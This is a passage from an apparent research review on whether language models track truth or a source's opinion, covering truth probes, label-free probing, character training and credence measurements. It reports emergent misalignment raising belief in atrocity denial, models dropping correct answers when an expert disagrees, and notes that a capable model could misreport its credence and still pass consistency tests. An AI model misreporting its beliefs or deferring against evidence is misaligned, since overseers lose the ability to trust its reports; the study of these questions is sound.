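Researchers could test the assumptions about facts and meaning on a working Predictor. Bengio and colleagues propose inspecting the Explainer's suggestions and comparing the Predictor's answers to factual questions with its answers to questions about what people claimed. Other tests would change one feature of a question at a time. For instance, rephrasing or translating a statement shouldn't change its probability, and contradictory statements shouldn't both receive high probabilities. Bengio and colleagues also suggest testing factual syntax on subjects where the training data consisted mostly of claims.

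Many of these checks would catch a confused Predictor but not one that consistently tracked a very good source, because an expert's opinion also stays the same in translation and a sensible expert doesn't accept contradictions. Comparing the two syntaxes is more useful, especially for claims on which a trusted source is known to be wrong. Experiments inside existing models can use such claims too.

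LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working version. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the theory in July, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the plan included a rough early version, which the mathematical guarantees probably wouldn't cover.

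For now, the nearest evidence comes from ordinary models. The Scientist AI's training would penalize inconsistent probabilities, and *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports how consistent seven existing models already are. In some questions, a model saw several sources' reports about a claim, along with the sources' track records. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability of the claim, the probability that one source was careful, the probability of the claim if that source was careful, and the probability of the claim if that source was careless. The last three estimates imply a probability for the claim, which should match the first estimate.

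Across all questions involving a hidden variable, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 missed by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Three of the other models had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. The best results suggest that a Predictor could learn this kind of consistency, but they don't show what its variables would represent, because a model that coherently estimated what R would assert would pass the same test.

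*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) comes closer to testing factual syntax. It describes training a model to accept statements inside a tag labelled "facts", then measuring how strongly words for falsity appeared in the model's internal activity. The score was 0.013 for false statements inside the tag and 0.010 for true ones, so the internal sign of falsity had almost disappeared. The training also weakened this sign, though much less, for untagged false statements in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The model had evidently learned to treat the tag as a mark of truth even when the tagged statements were false. If the Scientist AI learned its factual syntax equally well, a false claim in its factual records could do much more damage than the same claim recorded as something Dan said.

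## Experiments that set a source's opinion against the truth inside a model

To find out whether a truth probe tracks truth or somebody's opinion, researchers need statements on which the two differ.

### How a truth probe works

When a model processes a statement, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) follow a typical method. They take statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activations at the final full stop, when the model has processed the whole statement. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, this gives 4,096 numbers at each layer. They then subtract the average over all the training statements, which leaves a list h for each statement.

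The probe is a list of weights, w, one for each number in h. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results to get a total, w·h, and turns this into a probability:

P(the label is "true") = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the weights, w, until the probabilities fit the labels. Researchers call w a truth direction because a statement's score depends on how far its activations lie in that direction.

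Researchers often measure a probe's success by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and always scoring the false statement higher gives 0. They compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

A probe's truth score depends on the layer, the kind of statement and the prompt. A probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on simple statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 it got negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, so the failure on negations that Levinstein and Herrmann found may depend partly on which layers they probed. For arithmetic, true and false statements became separable only in later layers,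 and telling the model to judge correctness changed the direction that separated true from false.

### Probes trained without labels

Burns and colleagues introduced a way to train probes without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives the model a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The model's credences in the two answers should add up to 1, and Burns and colleagues thought that few other quantities inside a model would behave this way. If the probe outputs p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, training minimizes this penalty:

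[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The left-hand term is 0 if the outputs add up to 1. The right-hand term stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any classification can pass this test. Suppose we sort questions by whether they contain an even number of letters. For even questions, the probe outputs 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and for odd questions it does the opposite. The outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the penalty is 0. The same is true if we sort the questions by whether a particular chemist would answer yes. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the penalty, that for any probe and any classification, there is a probe with the same penalty that produces that classification.

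The proofs show that negation can't distinguish a model's credences from anyone else's. They don't show that a weighted sum of real activations can produce every classification, so which classification training finds is an empirical question.

Farquhar and colleagues tested label-free probes on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, using positive and negative film reviews. When they ended half the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", many of the probes learned to detect the extra word instead of the verdict on the film. They then introduced Alice in the prompt as an expert whom everyone agrees with, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive. The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was actually positive. Probes trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations contained the right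 answer, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes might not represent Alice's opinion either. The prompt contained the word for her view and, later, the word for the proposed answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the two words matched. In another experiment, which largely avoids this problem, they told the model that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, then presented a new text she had not yet commented on. On texts about companies, nearly half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Two other label-free methods usually gave the right answer.

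A prompt can also make probes more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes did better after a passage about a Professor Smith, who takes questions literally and avoids myths. Accuracy also improved when Farquhar, Varma and colleagues kept the instructions but removed the professor, so an improvement didn't require a named source for the model to simulate. The instructions may have made the question clearer, or they may have suggested a more careful writer without naming one.

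The researchers also looked for probes that had clearly found someone else's beliefs. They wrote statements implying a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping that contrast-consistent search would pick up those beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. Possible reasons they give include a bug, a model too weak to notice the pattern, and the hypothesis being wrong. Most of them remained 90 to 95% confident in the hypothesis, though one was at 75%. That confidence must come mainly from their general argument that simulating other people's beliefs helps a model predict text, and how many truth-like features this creates is disputed. Their successful experiments show only that a prominent opinion can mislead a label-free probe, not that models store opinions and truth in the same way.

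### Models trained on known sources

Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text they wrote themselves, because nobody knows exactly how reliable each writer is in ordinary training text. They invented arithmetic operators and gave each one a true and a false interpretation. For one operator, combining 3 and 2 might give 5 on the true interpretation and 1 on the false one. Each line of text named an agent and gave that agent's answer to a problem. Truthful agents used the true interpretation 80 to 100% of the time, and untruthful agents used it 0 to 20% of the time.

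When some agents were truthful about every operator, a probe could predict fairly well whether the model was about to give a true answer. When each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, the probe did worse and its results varied more. The same pattern appeared when the model predicted an agent's answers for an operator missing from that agent's training examples. If the training text included a group of consistently truthful agents, the model predicted that another truthful agent would be right. Otherwise, it predicted that even the most truthful new agent would be wrong, because the most similar agent in the training text was wrong about that operator.

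Joshi and colleagues also trained probes to read the answers themselves just before the model gave one. Whichever agent the line named, the probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time. Comparison probes for the answer to an unrelated sum were right less than 48% and about 25% of the time, respectively. The model therefore seems to compute both answers and then output the one that suits the agent.

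This is good evidence that a model can separate what an agent will say from other possible answers. But one interpretation counted as true only because Joshi and colleagues labeled it true and the truthful agents mostly used it. The invented world had no measurements and no consequences for being wrong, so the true answer was the same as the truthful group's usual answer.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer factual questions correctly if the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors if it named Bob. In one dataset, Bob thinks that the largest city in a region is its capital. In another, he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

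They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They point out that a probe trained this way could be reading either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same for Alice. On Bob's prompts, where the two differ, probes in the middle layers mostly still tracked the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer.

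Mallen and colleagues scored each method on a scale from the performance of a probe trained on Bob's answers to that of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method covered 89% of this distance. When the questions were also harder than any the probe had trained on, it covered about 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 on a scale from 0.53 to 0.87. Probes trained on Bob's answers didn't start following the model's output on Alice's prompts, which suggests that both answers remain available inside the models whoever is speaking.

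These results show that the models represented truth separately from Bob's opinion. They don't show the same for Alice, whose answers in training were always correct. An internal quantity that tracked what Alice would say, even in prompts that named only Bob, would have passed all these tests.

### A professor and a political leaning

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) retested the idea behind the Alice experiment on a wider range of methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some methods prompted the model directly, in one case using its own earlier answers as examples. Others trained probes without labels, or with labels only for easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. Still others combined the predictions of more than a hundred probes.

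Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B one correct and one incorrect solution to each of a set of school maths problems, and each method they tested had to pick the correct one. They then added a line beginning "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when they instead added extra punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense.

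Part of that loss could be reasonable. Suppose the solutions themselves favour the first answer by 4:1, but the professor backs the second, and professors are normally right nine times in ten. The combined odds on the first answer are then 4:9, so its probability should fall from 0.8 to about 0.31. The professor in the experiment was right only half the time, but the model couldn't tell that from a single prompt. A probe that follows the professor may therefore be tracking the model's estimate of the truth, which is sensible except that it overrates professors' reliability.

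Another of their tests is harder to explain this way. It used political statements that a fact-checking site had assessed, chosen so that a statement's political leaning did not predict its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes of one particular type.

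Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with value judgements about politics, using the larger Llama 3.1 70B. An estimate of truth should be confident about the maths and stay near the middle on the value judgements, whereas an estimate of what some group of writers would assert could be confident about both. They measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths. A method that treated both kinds of statement alike would get 50%, and no method thatworked without labels for the task reached 60%. A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that one prompting method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, which looks much more like the opinion of a type of writer than like truth.

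### Fifteen characters from the past

The experiments with Alice, Bob and the professor put a source in the prompt, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues made the model play the source. Ten of their 15 characters are historical people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer, which reduce the risk that the results depend on the details of one famous person's life.

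For each character, Sturgeon and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write 120 statements of each of several kinds. The main ones were:

| Kind of statement | True today? | Would the character agree? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | No | Yes | For Darwin, that the aether transmits light waves |
| Era-false | No | No | For Darwin, a misconception already debunked by 1882 |
| Era-true | Yes | Yes | A fact that people accepted then and accept now |
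| Era-disbelieved | Yes | No | Germ theory, for someone who lived before the 1850s |

The important comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements. Both are false, so an internal quantity that tracks only truth should be similar for both, while one that tracks the character's opinion should differ between them.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared five ways of changing a model. Four of them produce the historical characters:

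- A prompt describes the character's life, style and limits of knowledge.
- The prompt contains up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning trains the model on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Open Character Training starts with a short written account of the character's outlook. The model trains on another model's answers based on that account, and then on descriptions of itself as the character.

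The fifth is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, in this case harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects as well. It involves no historical character. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with repeats on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

They trained their truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model and put its scores on the scale described earlier, from 0 (false) to 1 (true). They also tested behaviour. They put a false claim in the model's mouth, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from it. The main results for Llama were:

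| Training | Rise in truth score | What the rise measures | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | Era-believed statements | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | Era-believed statements, minus the change for era-false ones | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | Statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible | 56% | 82% |

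The three rises measure different things, so the table doesn't establish that emergent misalignment changes a model's view of the truth about twice as much as character training does. The 0.124 also comes from layer 30, where Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on statements in a chat format. At layer 56, where the probe did transfer, the figure was 0.201 for character training and within 0.04 of zero for persona fine-tuning. This fairer comparison supports their conclusion that character training goes deeper than persona fine-tuning. On Qwen, the rises for the three kinds of training were 0.04, 0.089 and 0.15, in the same order as on Llama.

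Persona fine-tuning is the clearest case of a model's assertions changing while its truth scores hardly move. The models' behaviour under challenge fits this. They defended era-true statements 65% of the time, era-believed ones 14% of the time and era-false ones almost never, although their character would have asserted the era-believed falsehoods with as much conviction as the truths. The challenge mentions experts, so a model might back down out of deference to them, whatever it represents as true, but deference alone would not explain why the models defended the truths so much more often.

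After character training, the separation was less clean. The models gave higher scores to falsehoods believed in the character's era and lower scores to truths that the character's contemporaries rejected. They also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The training could have changed what the model treats as true, or the new probe could have partly found the character's opinions, since the truth direction had rotated far from the original (cosine similarity 0.40). When Sturgeon and colleagues used the original probe, they still found the higher scores for the falsehoods but not the lower scores for the rejected truths.

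Emergent misalignment raised the truth scores of statements denying atrocities by 0.29, conspiracy theories by 0.16 and ordinary factual errors by only 0.01. Many of the other statements are partly moral judgements, such as calling a dictator a visionary, so higher scores for them may reflect a change in values. But the largest increase was for denials of documented atrocities, which are plain factual errors. The behaviour tests are less informative here, because these models also defended ordinary errors whose truth scores had barely changed.

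### Endorsement and truth as separate directions

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the model represents "this character would agree" and "this is true" as the same thing. They trained a second probe to separate era-believed statements from era-false ones, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, about as close to perpendicular as two random directions would be. The truth probe barely distinguished the two groups of falsehoods. On its original scale, its average score was −1.10 for era-believed statements and −0.97 for era-false ones, compared with +0.41 for era-true statements.

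This is the strongest evidence so far that models keep truth separate from a particular source's opinion, but the way Claude generated the statements is a weakness. For the era-believed group, the instructions asked for superseded theories and genuine misconceptions of the period. For the era-false group, they suggested fabricated historical claims and errors already exposed at the time. Both groups covered similar topics, but the second probe may have learned to recognize a type of falsehood rather than whether anyone agreed with it.

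One result also supports Sturgeon and colleagues' worry that their truth probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text. After persona fine-tuning, era-believed falsehoods scored 0.43, a rise of 0.05, so they started at about 0.38. That is far above the average for false statements, which suggests that the probe's score partly reflects how plausible a statement sounds. But a probe that mainly measured how often people write something should probably score famous discredited theories above fabricated claims, and this one scored the fabricated claims slightly higher.

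The small effects of role-play have a similar problem. When the prompt contained 32 facts about a character's life, truth scores fell for every kind of statement, but they fell less for era-believed statements than for era-false ones, by 0.88 on the probe's original scale. The difference was 0.67 with facts about other characters' lives and 0.33 with encyclopedia facts. In Llama, much of the effect therefore seems to come from the general subject matter, not from the opinions of the person being played. In Qwen, only facts about the right character had a positive effect.

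Even if the truth probe has none of these problems, the difficulty with labels remains, because the probe might track what a well-informed modern writer would say. The model could keep a variable for what such a writer would say while it plays Darwin, just as it could keep one for truth.

### Whether models learn who is reliable

A model has to work out which sources are reliable before it can represent a very reliable source as reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) suggests that training alone may lead to this. The model would then have the main thing it needs to construct an ideal source, since it could extend the pattern from unreliable sources to reliable ones and then to a perfect one.

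Models change their answers more or less often depending on how reliable a prompt says a source is. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) had models answer yes-or-no questions from a passage of evidence, then told them that another assistant disagreed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer 7.8% of the time when the prompt described that assistant as a specialist. The rate fell to 1.4% when the prompt added that the specialist might be wrong, and rose to 8.8% when it instead mentioned a good track record. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the corresponding rates were 8%, 4% and 12%.

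This responsiveness didn't make the models more accurate. Of the nine models Tang and Lin tested, only Claude Opus 4.8 didn't lose accuracy when an expert disagreed, and it hardly ever changed its answer. The experiment measured only behaviour, and the prompt stated the source's reliability outright. It doesn't show whether a model tracks reliability it has to learn from a source's record in the training text, or whether it stores that reliability separately from the truth of what the source says.

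### Raising a source's accuracy to 100%

All these experiments rely on cases where the source is wrong. An ideal source is never wrong, so they can't test whether a model represents its opinions separately from the truth. If Sturgeon and colleagues had trained a second probe on an ideal source's opinions, it would have had the same labels as the truth probe, and the two directions would have matched regardless of what the model represented. Their results are evidence only against the idea that a model represents nothing but the opinions of ordinary people.

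A synthetic experiment could approach the ideal source gradually. Joshi and colleagues' invented arithmetic would be a good starting point, with a source called R whose accuracy the researchers raise from 80% to 100%. R's mistakes should follow a rule, because a model can't predict random mistakes and so would have no separate answer for R to represent. For example, R could use the false interpretation whenever the two numbers in a sum add up to a multiple of 5. If both numbers range from 1 to 1,000, this gives a million possible pairs, and less frequent multiples make R more accurate:

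| R is wrong if the numbers add up to a multiple of | R's accuracy | Pairs on which R is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 200,000 |
| 20 | 95% | 50,000 |
| 100 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| (never wrong) | 100% | 0 |

The training text would also need two other sources, Cara and Dan, who are right 80% of the time and whose mistakes follow different rules. Some lines should name no source and give only the outcome of a longer calculation that starts from the true result. Like a salt's solubility, the truth would then have effects that don't pass through anyone's opinion.

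Researchers would train a separate model for each level of accuracy and check that each one has learned R's mistakes, since a small model might miss the rarest ones. They would then train one probe to read the true result and another to read R's answer, and test both on pairs where R is wrong. They could also alter the model's activations along each probe's direction. If the model has a separate variable for R, changing it should change the model's predictions of what R will say, but not its predictions for Cara, Dan and the longer calculations.

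At 100% accuracy the two probes would have identical labels, so this comparison would no longer work. Researchers could instead briefly continue training that model on lines in which R has started to make mistakes, then test it on the lines that name no source. If one variable had represented both R's opinion and the truth, R's new mistakes should spread into the longer calculations. If the variables were separate, those calculations should stay correct. The extra training might itself create a second variable, so researchers would need to check for spreading after very few steps. They could also check whether the test is reliable by running it on the 99% model, for which they already have an answer from the probes.

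The result isn't obvious in advance. As in the earlier calculation with three sources, a separate variable for the truth improves predictions less and less as R becomes more accurate, so the model might merge the truth with R's answer even before R reaches 100%. It would then use R's answer wherever it needed the truth. Alternatively, it might treat R like any other source, by working out the true result and then applying that source's usual mistakes. R makes no mistakes at 100%, so its answer would be the true result and wouldn't need a separate variable. Both models would give the same probabilities, and both would fit the claim that a single variable represents the truth and R's answer. But R's new mistakes would be likely to spread only in the first model, because it gets the truth from R.

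Even a clear result would apply only to a perfect source that appears in the training text. To study a source that the model has to construct from a description, researchers could take a model trained on ordinary text, teach it invented facts through named sources of varying accuracy, and ask it about a source that a prompt describes as always right.

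## Measurements of whether a model has a single credence

The deflationary argument compares what a source would say with the model's credence, P(p), and assumes the model has exactly one. A researcher can try to measure this credence by asking the model for a probability, offering it a bet, counting how often it answers yes, or training a probe on its activations. If these methods give different numbers, it isn't clear which number the source's predicted assertion should equal.

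Levinstein and Herrmann later argued that one such reading isn't enough to justify saying that a model has beliefs. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists their four conditions as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Several experiments address the last condition by checking whether a model acts on the credence it reports.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a model's credence from many answers at once. They gave nine models 500 cases of each of three kinds: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players of the party game Werewolf who might secretly be werewolves, and social science experiments in which either of two groups might have the higher average.

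Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Some of these stated a probability above which the model should act, while others implied the same threshold through a bet or through how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability of illness is above a third.

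Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number for each case, z, explains all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision it has the form:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of z are log(z / (1 − z)). The values of α and β depend on the prompt but not on the case, and β is positive, so a higher z always makes acting more likely. The stated probability is a noisy reading of z. On new cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

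For the most capable models, these predictions put 80 to 95% of pairs of answers in the right order and explained 60 to 90% of the variation. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number hardly improved the predictions, which is good evidence that one credence per case was enough.

A single stated probability also predicted nearly as well as all the other answers together. For the best models, its improvement over guessing was over 90% as large as theirs. For example, guessing orders 50% of pairs correctly, so if the full set of answers ordered 90% correctly and the stated probability alone ordered 87%, the ratio would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%.

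This measure depends only on the order of the cases, so a model that always stated half the probability it acted on would get a perfect score. But the deflationary argument works only if the numbers match too. Smolin and Wilder checked this separately by estimating the value of z at which each model was as likely to act as not. Of the three models they show, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms.

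The credence also depended on what the model had just written. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then took several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in those probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model's credence that the salt dissolves might therefore be 0.6 in one conversation and 0.8 in another, so "the model's credence" may need to mean its credence at a particular point in a particular conversation.

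None of the 16 prompts included a question about what a source would say. If z were the model's estimate of a good doctor's opinion, it could predict the screening decisions just as well.

### Decisions that reveal more than stated probabilities

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. When asked separately, it diagnoses 50 of them with the disease. If 20 of those 50 are ill, and 10 of the other 50, the probability of illness is 40% for patients the model diagnosed and 20% for the rest. The stated probability is calibrated, but it leaves out information contained in the diagnoses.

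Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turned this into a test. If a model really acts on its stated probability, then:

P(ill given stated probability and decision) = P(ill given stated probability)

They proved that this holds for a wide class of decision-makers, including ones that choose partly at random, without assuming anything about which mistakes the decision-maker most wants to avoid. They then asked the models for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide.

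All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the test, though often not by much. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting illness by an average of 5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 with extended reasoning, and by 15% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The average was 16% for heart disease but only 2% for children with a fever. (GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the gap may be smaller in current models.)

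The models could have failed without having a second, hidden credence. If a model reasons from scratch in each conversation, its stated probability will vary by chance, and any further answer about the same patient will add some information. Smolin and Wilder's finding about reasoning makes this explanation plausible.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions moved consistently in one direction as the stated probability rose. Decisions met the strict version of this requirement in nine of the 16 combinations, and only one combination, Llama 4 Scout on fever, clearly violated a weaker version. Passing both tests shows that some near-rational agent with the stated credence could have made the same decisions, but a capable enough model could deliberately misreport its credence and still pass.

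The models did worse on coherence. Yamin and colleagues asked them for the probability of illness before and after revealing a further fact about the patient, and for the probability of each value that fact could take. These probabilities were often inconsistent with one another, and the models whose decisions best matched their stated credences weren't necessarily the most coherent. A credence can therefore guide a model's decisions without meeting the argument's third premise. Potash's later results, in which the best models missed by less than two percentage points, suggest that the incoherence is shrinking.

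### Whether activations contain more than answers

If a probe can extract better estimates from a model's activations than the model gives in its answers, there are at least two candidates for the model's credence. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with answers in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both now very old. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on all three datasets, by about one percentage point on one and by up to 21 on another. Much of the advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong were rare on two of the three datasets.

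The probes also had the benefit of labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the probe on the original model on two of the three datasets.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap with a more careful definition. The paper used about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. It measured knowledge by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and counting the share of pairs in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. It compared a probe with three scores based on outputs: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

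One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Two correct answers and four incorrect ones gave eight pairs to rank. The best output score ranked five pairs correctly and the probe ranked all eight, a relative advantage of 60%. Across three models, the average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. A smaller test on Qwen3 32B gave 12.5%. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

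In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) also reported an advantage for activations. Using only 50 labelled questions, they found a direction in the activations that identified the right answer more often than the models' own probabilities did, by up to 32 percentage points on factual tests and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. The five models they tested were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

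This comparison may have understated how well the models can answer. It scored each answer option separately, by the probability the model assigned to its text. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that this method leaves the other options out of the model's input. The usual alternative is to list all the options with letters and check which letter the model gives the highest probability. A model that can compare the options might do considerably better, which would leave less for a probe to add.

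Asking a model directly whether an answer is correct can produce misleading scores if researchers read the reply at the wrong point. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a software library that reads the probability of "True" where the model is about to write something else. The library's scores were no better than chance on one test and worse than chance on another. Gekhman and colleagues' best output score also used the probability of "True", but nothing suggests that their code had this fault.

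Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced the gap in a simpler task. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from premises in the prompt. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters said yes all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid, while a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Most of that information was also in the model's output. Its score for "yes" minus its score for "no" was usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887, but the difference was always above zero, the cutoff for answering yes. Raising the cutoff increased accuracy from 50% to 81%.

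In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the output's. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. A wrong cutoff can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, however, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change their order. The studies differ in several other ways:

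| Study | Models | Task | Comparison | Advantage of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Four, with 8 to 32 billion parameters or slightly fewer | Ranking sampled answers to obscure factual questions | Probe against the best of three output scores | 12.5 to 57%, relative |
| Villuri and colleagues | Qwen3, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Checking logical conclusions | Probe against the yes-minus-no score | 0.008 to 0.076 in AUROC |
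| *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) | One Qwen and one Llama model | Detecting errors about identifiers and in multiple-choice answers | Activations and outputs together against outputs alone | 0.0016 to 0.0596 in AUROC |

If an output score ranks 50% of pairs correctly and a probe ranks 70% correctly, the gap is 20 percentage points in absolute terms but 40% in relative terms, which can make it seem much larger. The gap also depends on how the output is read, since a better method leaves less for the probe to add.

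The tasks may matter most, since the prompt in the logic task contains everything the model needs, whereas a question about a record label requires it to recall an obscure fact. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) fits this pattern. It found that a simple model trained on activations often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, particularly for less common statistics, and even for a reasoning model. The pattern is not settled, however, because *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations predicted whether an answer was correct only about three percentage points better than features of the question did, and no better on obscure questions.

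Villuri and colleagues also warn that visible features of an answer can predict its correctness as well as a probe can. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in their test questions out of the probe's training data, so the probe couldn't memorize facts about them, but it could still have used general features of the wording.

Any remaining gap limits the usefulness of an imagined expert. The model's prediction of what a perfectly reliable chemist would say is itself an output, so it may miss the same information as the model's ordinary answers. Even if P(A) exactly equalled the model's stated credence, a probe could give a better estimate.

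### Equal credences with different weights

If one coin has landed heads once in two tosses and another has landed heads 20 times in 40, someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should give each coin a 0.5 probability of heads. After each coin lands heads once more, the probabilities should be 0.6 for the first and about 0.51 for the second. The two credences were equal before the extra toss but had different weights, because different amounts of evidence supported them.

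Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this weight in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave a model evidence about a coin, added new tosses, and measured how much its final estimate depended on each. The weight in tosses is:

w = m × a / S

Here m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final estimate depends on the old proportion of heads, and S is how strongly it depends on the new proportion. For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is four times S, so w is 64.

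Li and colleagues presented the 64 old tosses either as a full sequence or as a summary of the counts. Both contain the same evidence about the coin, so they should have the same weight. Depending on the model, the sequence had the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the summary had the weight of 9 to 151. Larger models were no closer to 64. In five of the six models that the researchers ran on their own machines, sequences and summaries that had produced the same estimate produced different estimates after the same 16 new tosses. One estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other, and which one moved further depended on the model.

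Some of the smaller models didn't have a single current estimate. When Llama 3.1 8B predicted the next toss, its predictions fairly closely followed the proportion of heads in a sequence of 64 tosses but almost ignored the probability stated by a source. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, it followed the source and almost ignored the sequence. Li and colleagues suggest that such models have at best one degree of belief for each way of measuring it. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results, which show a single credence mainly in the strongest models.

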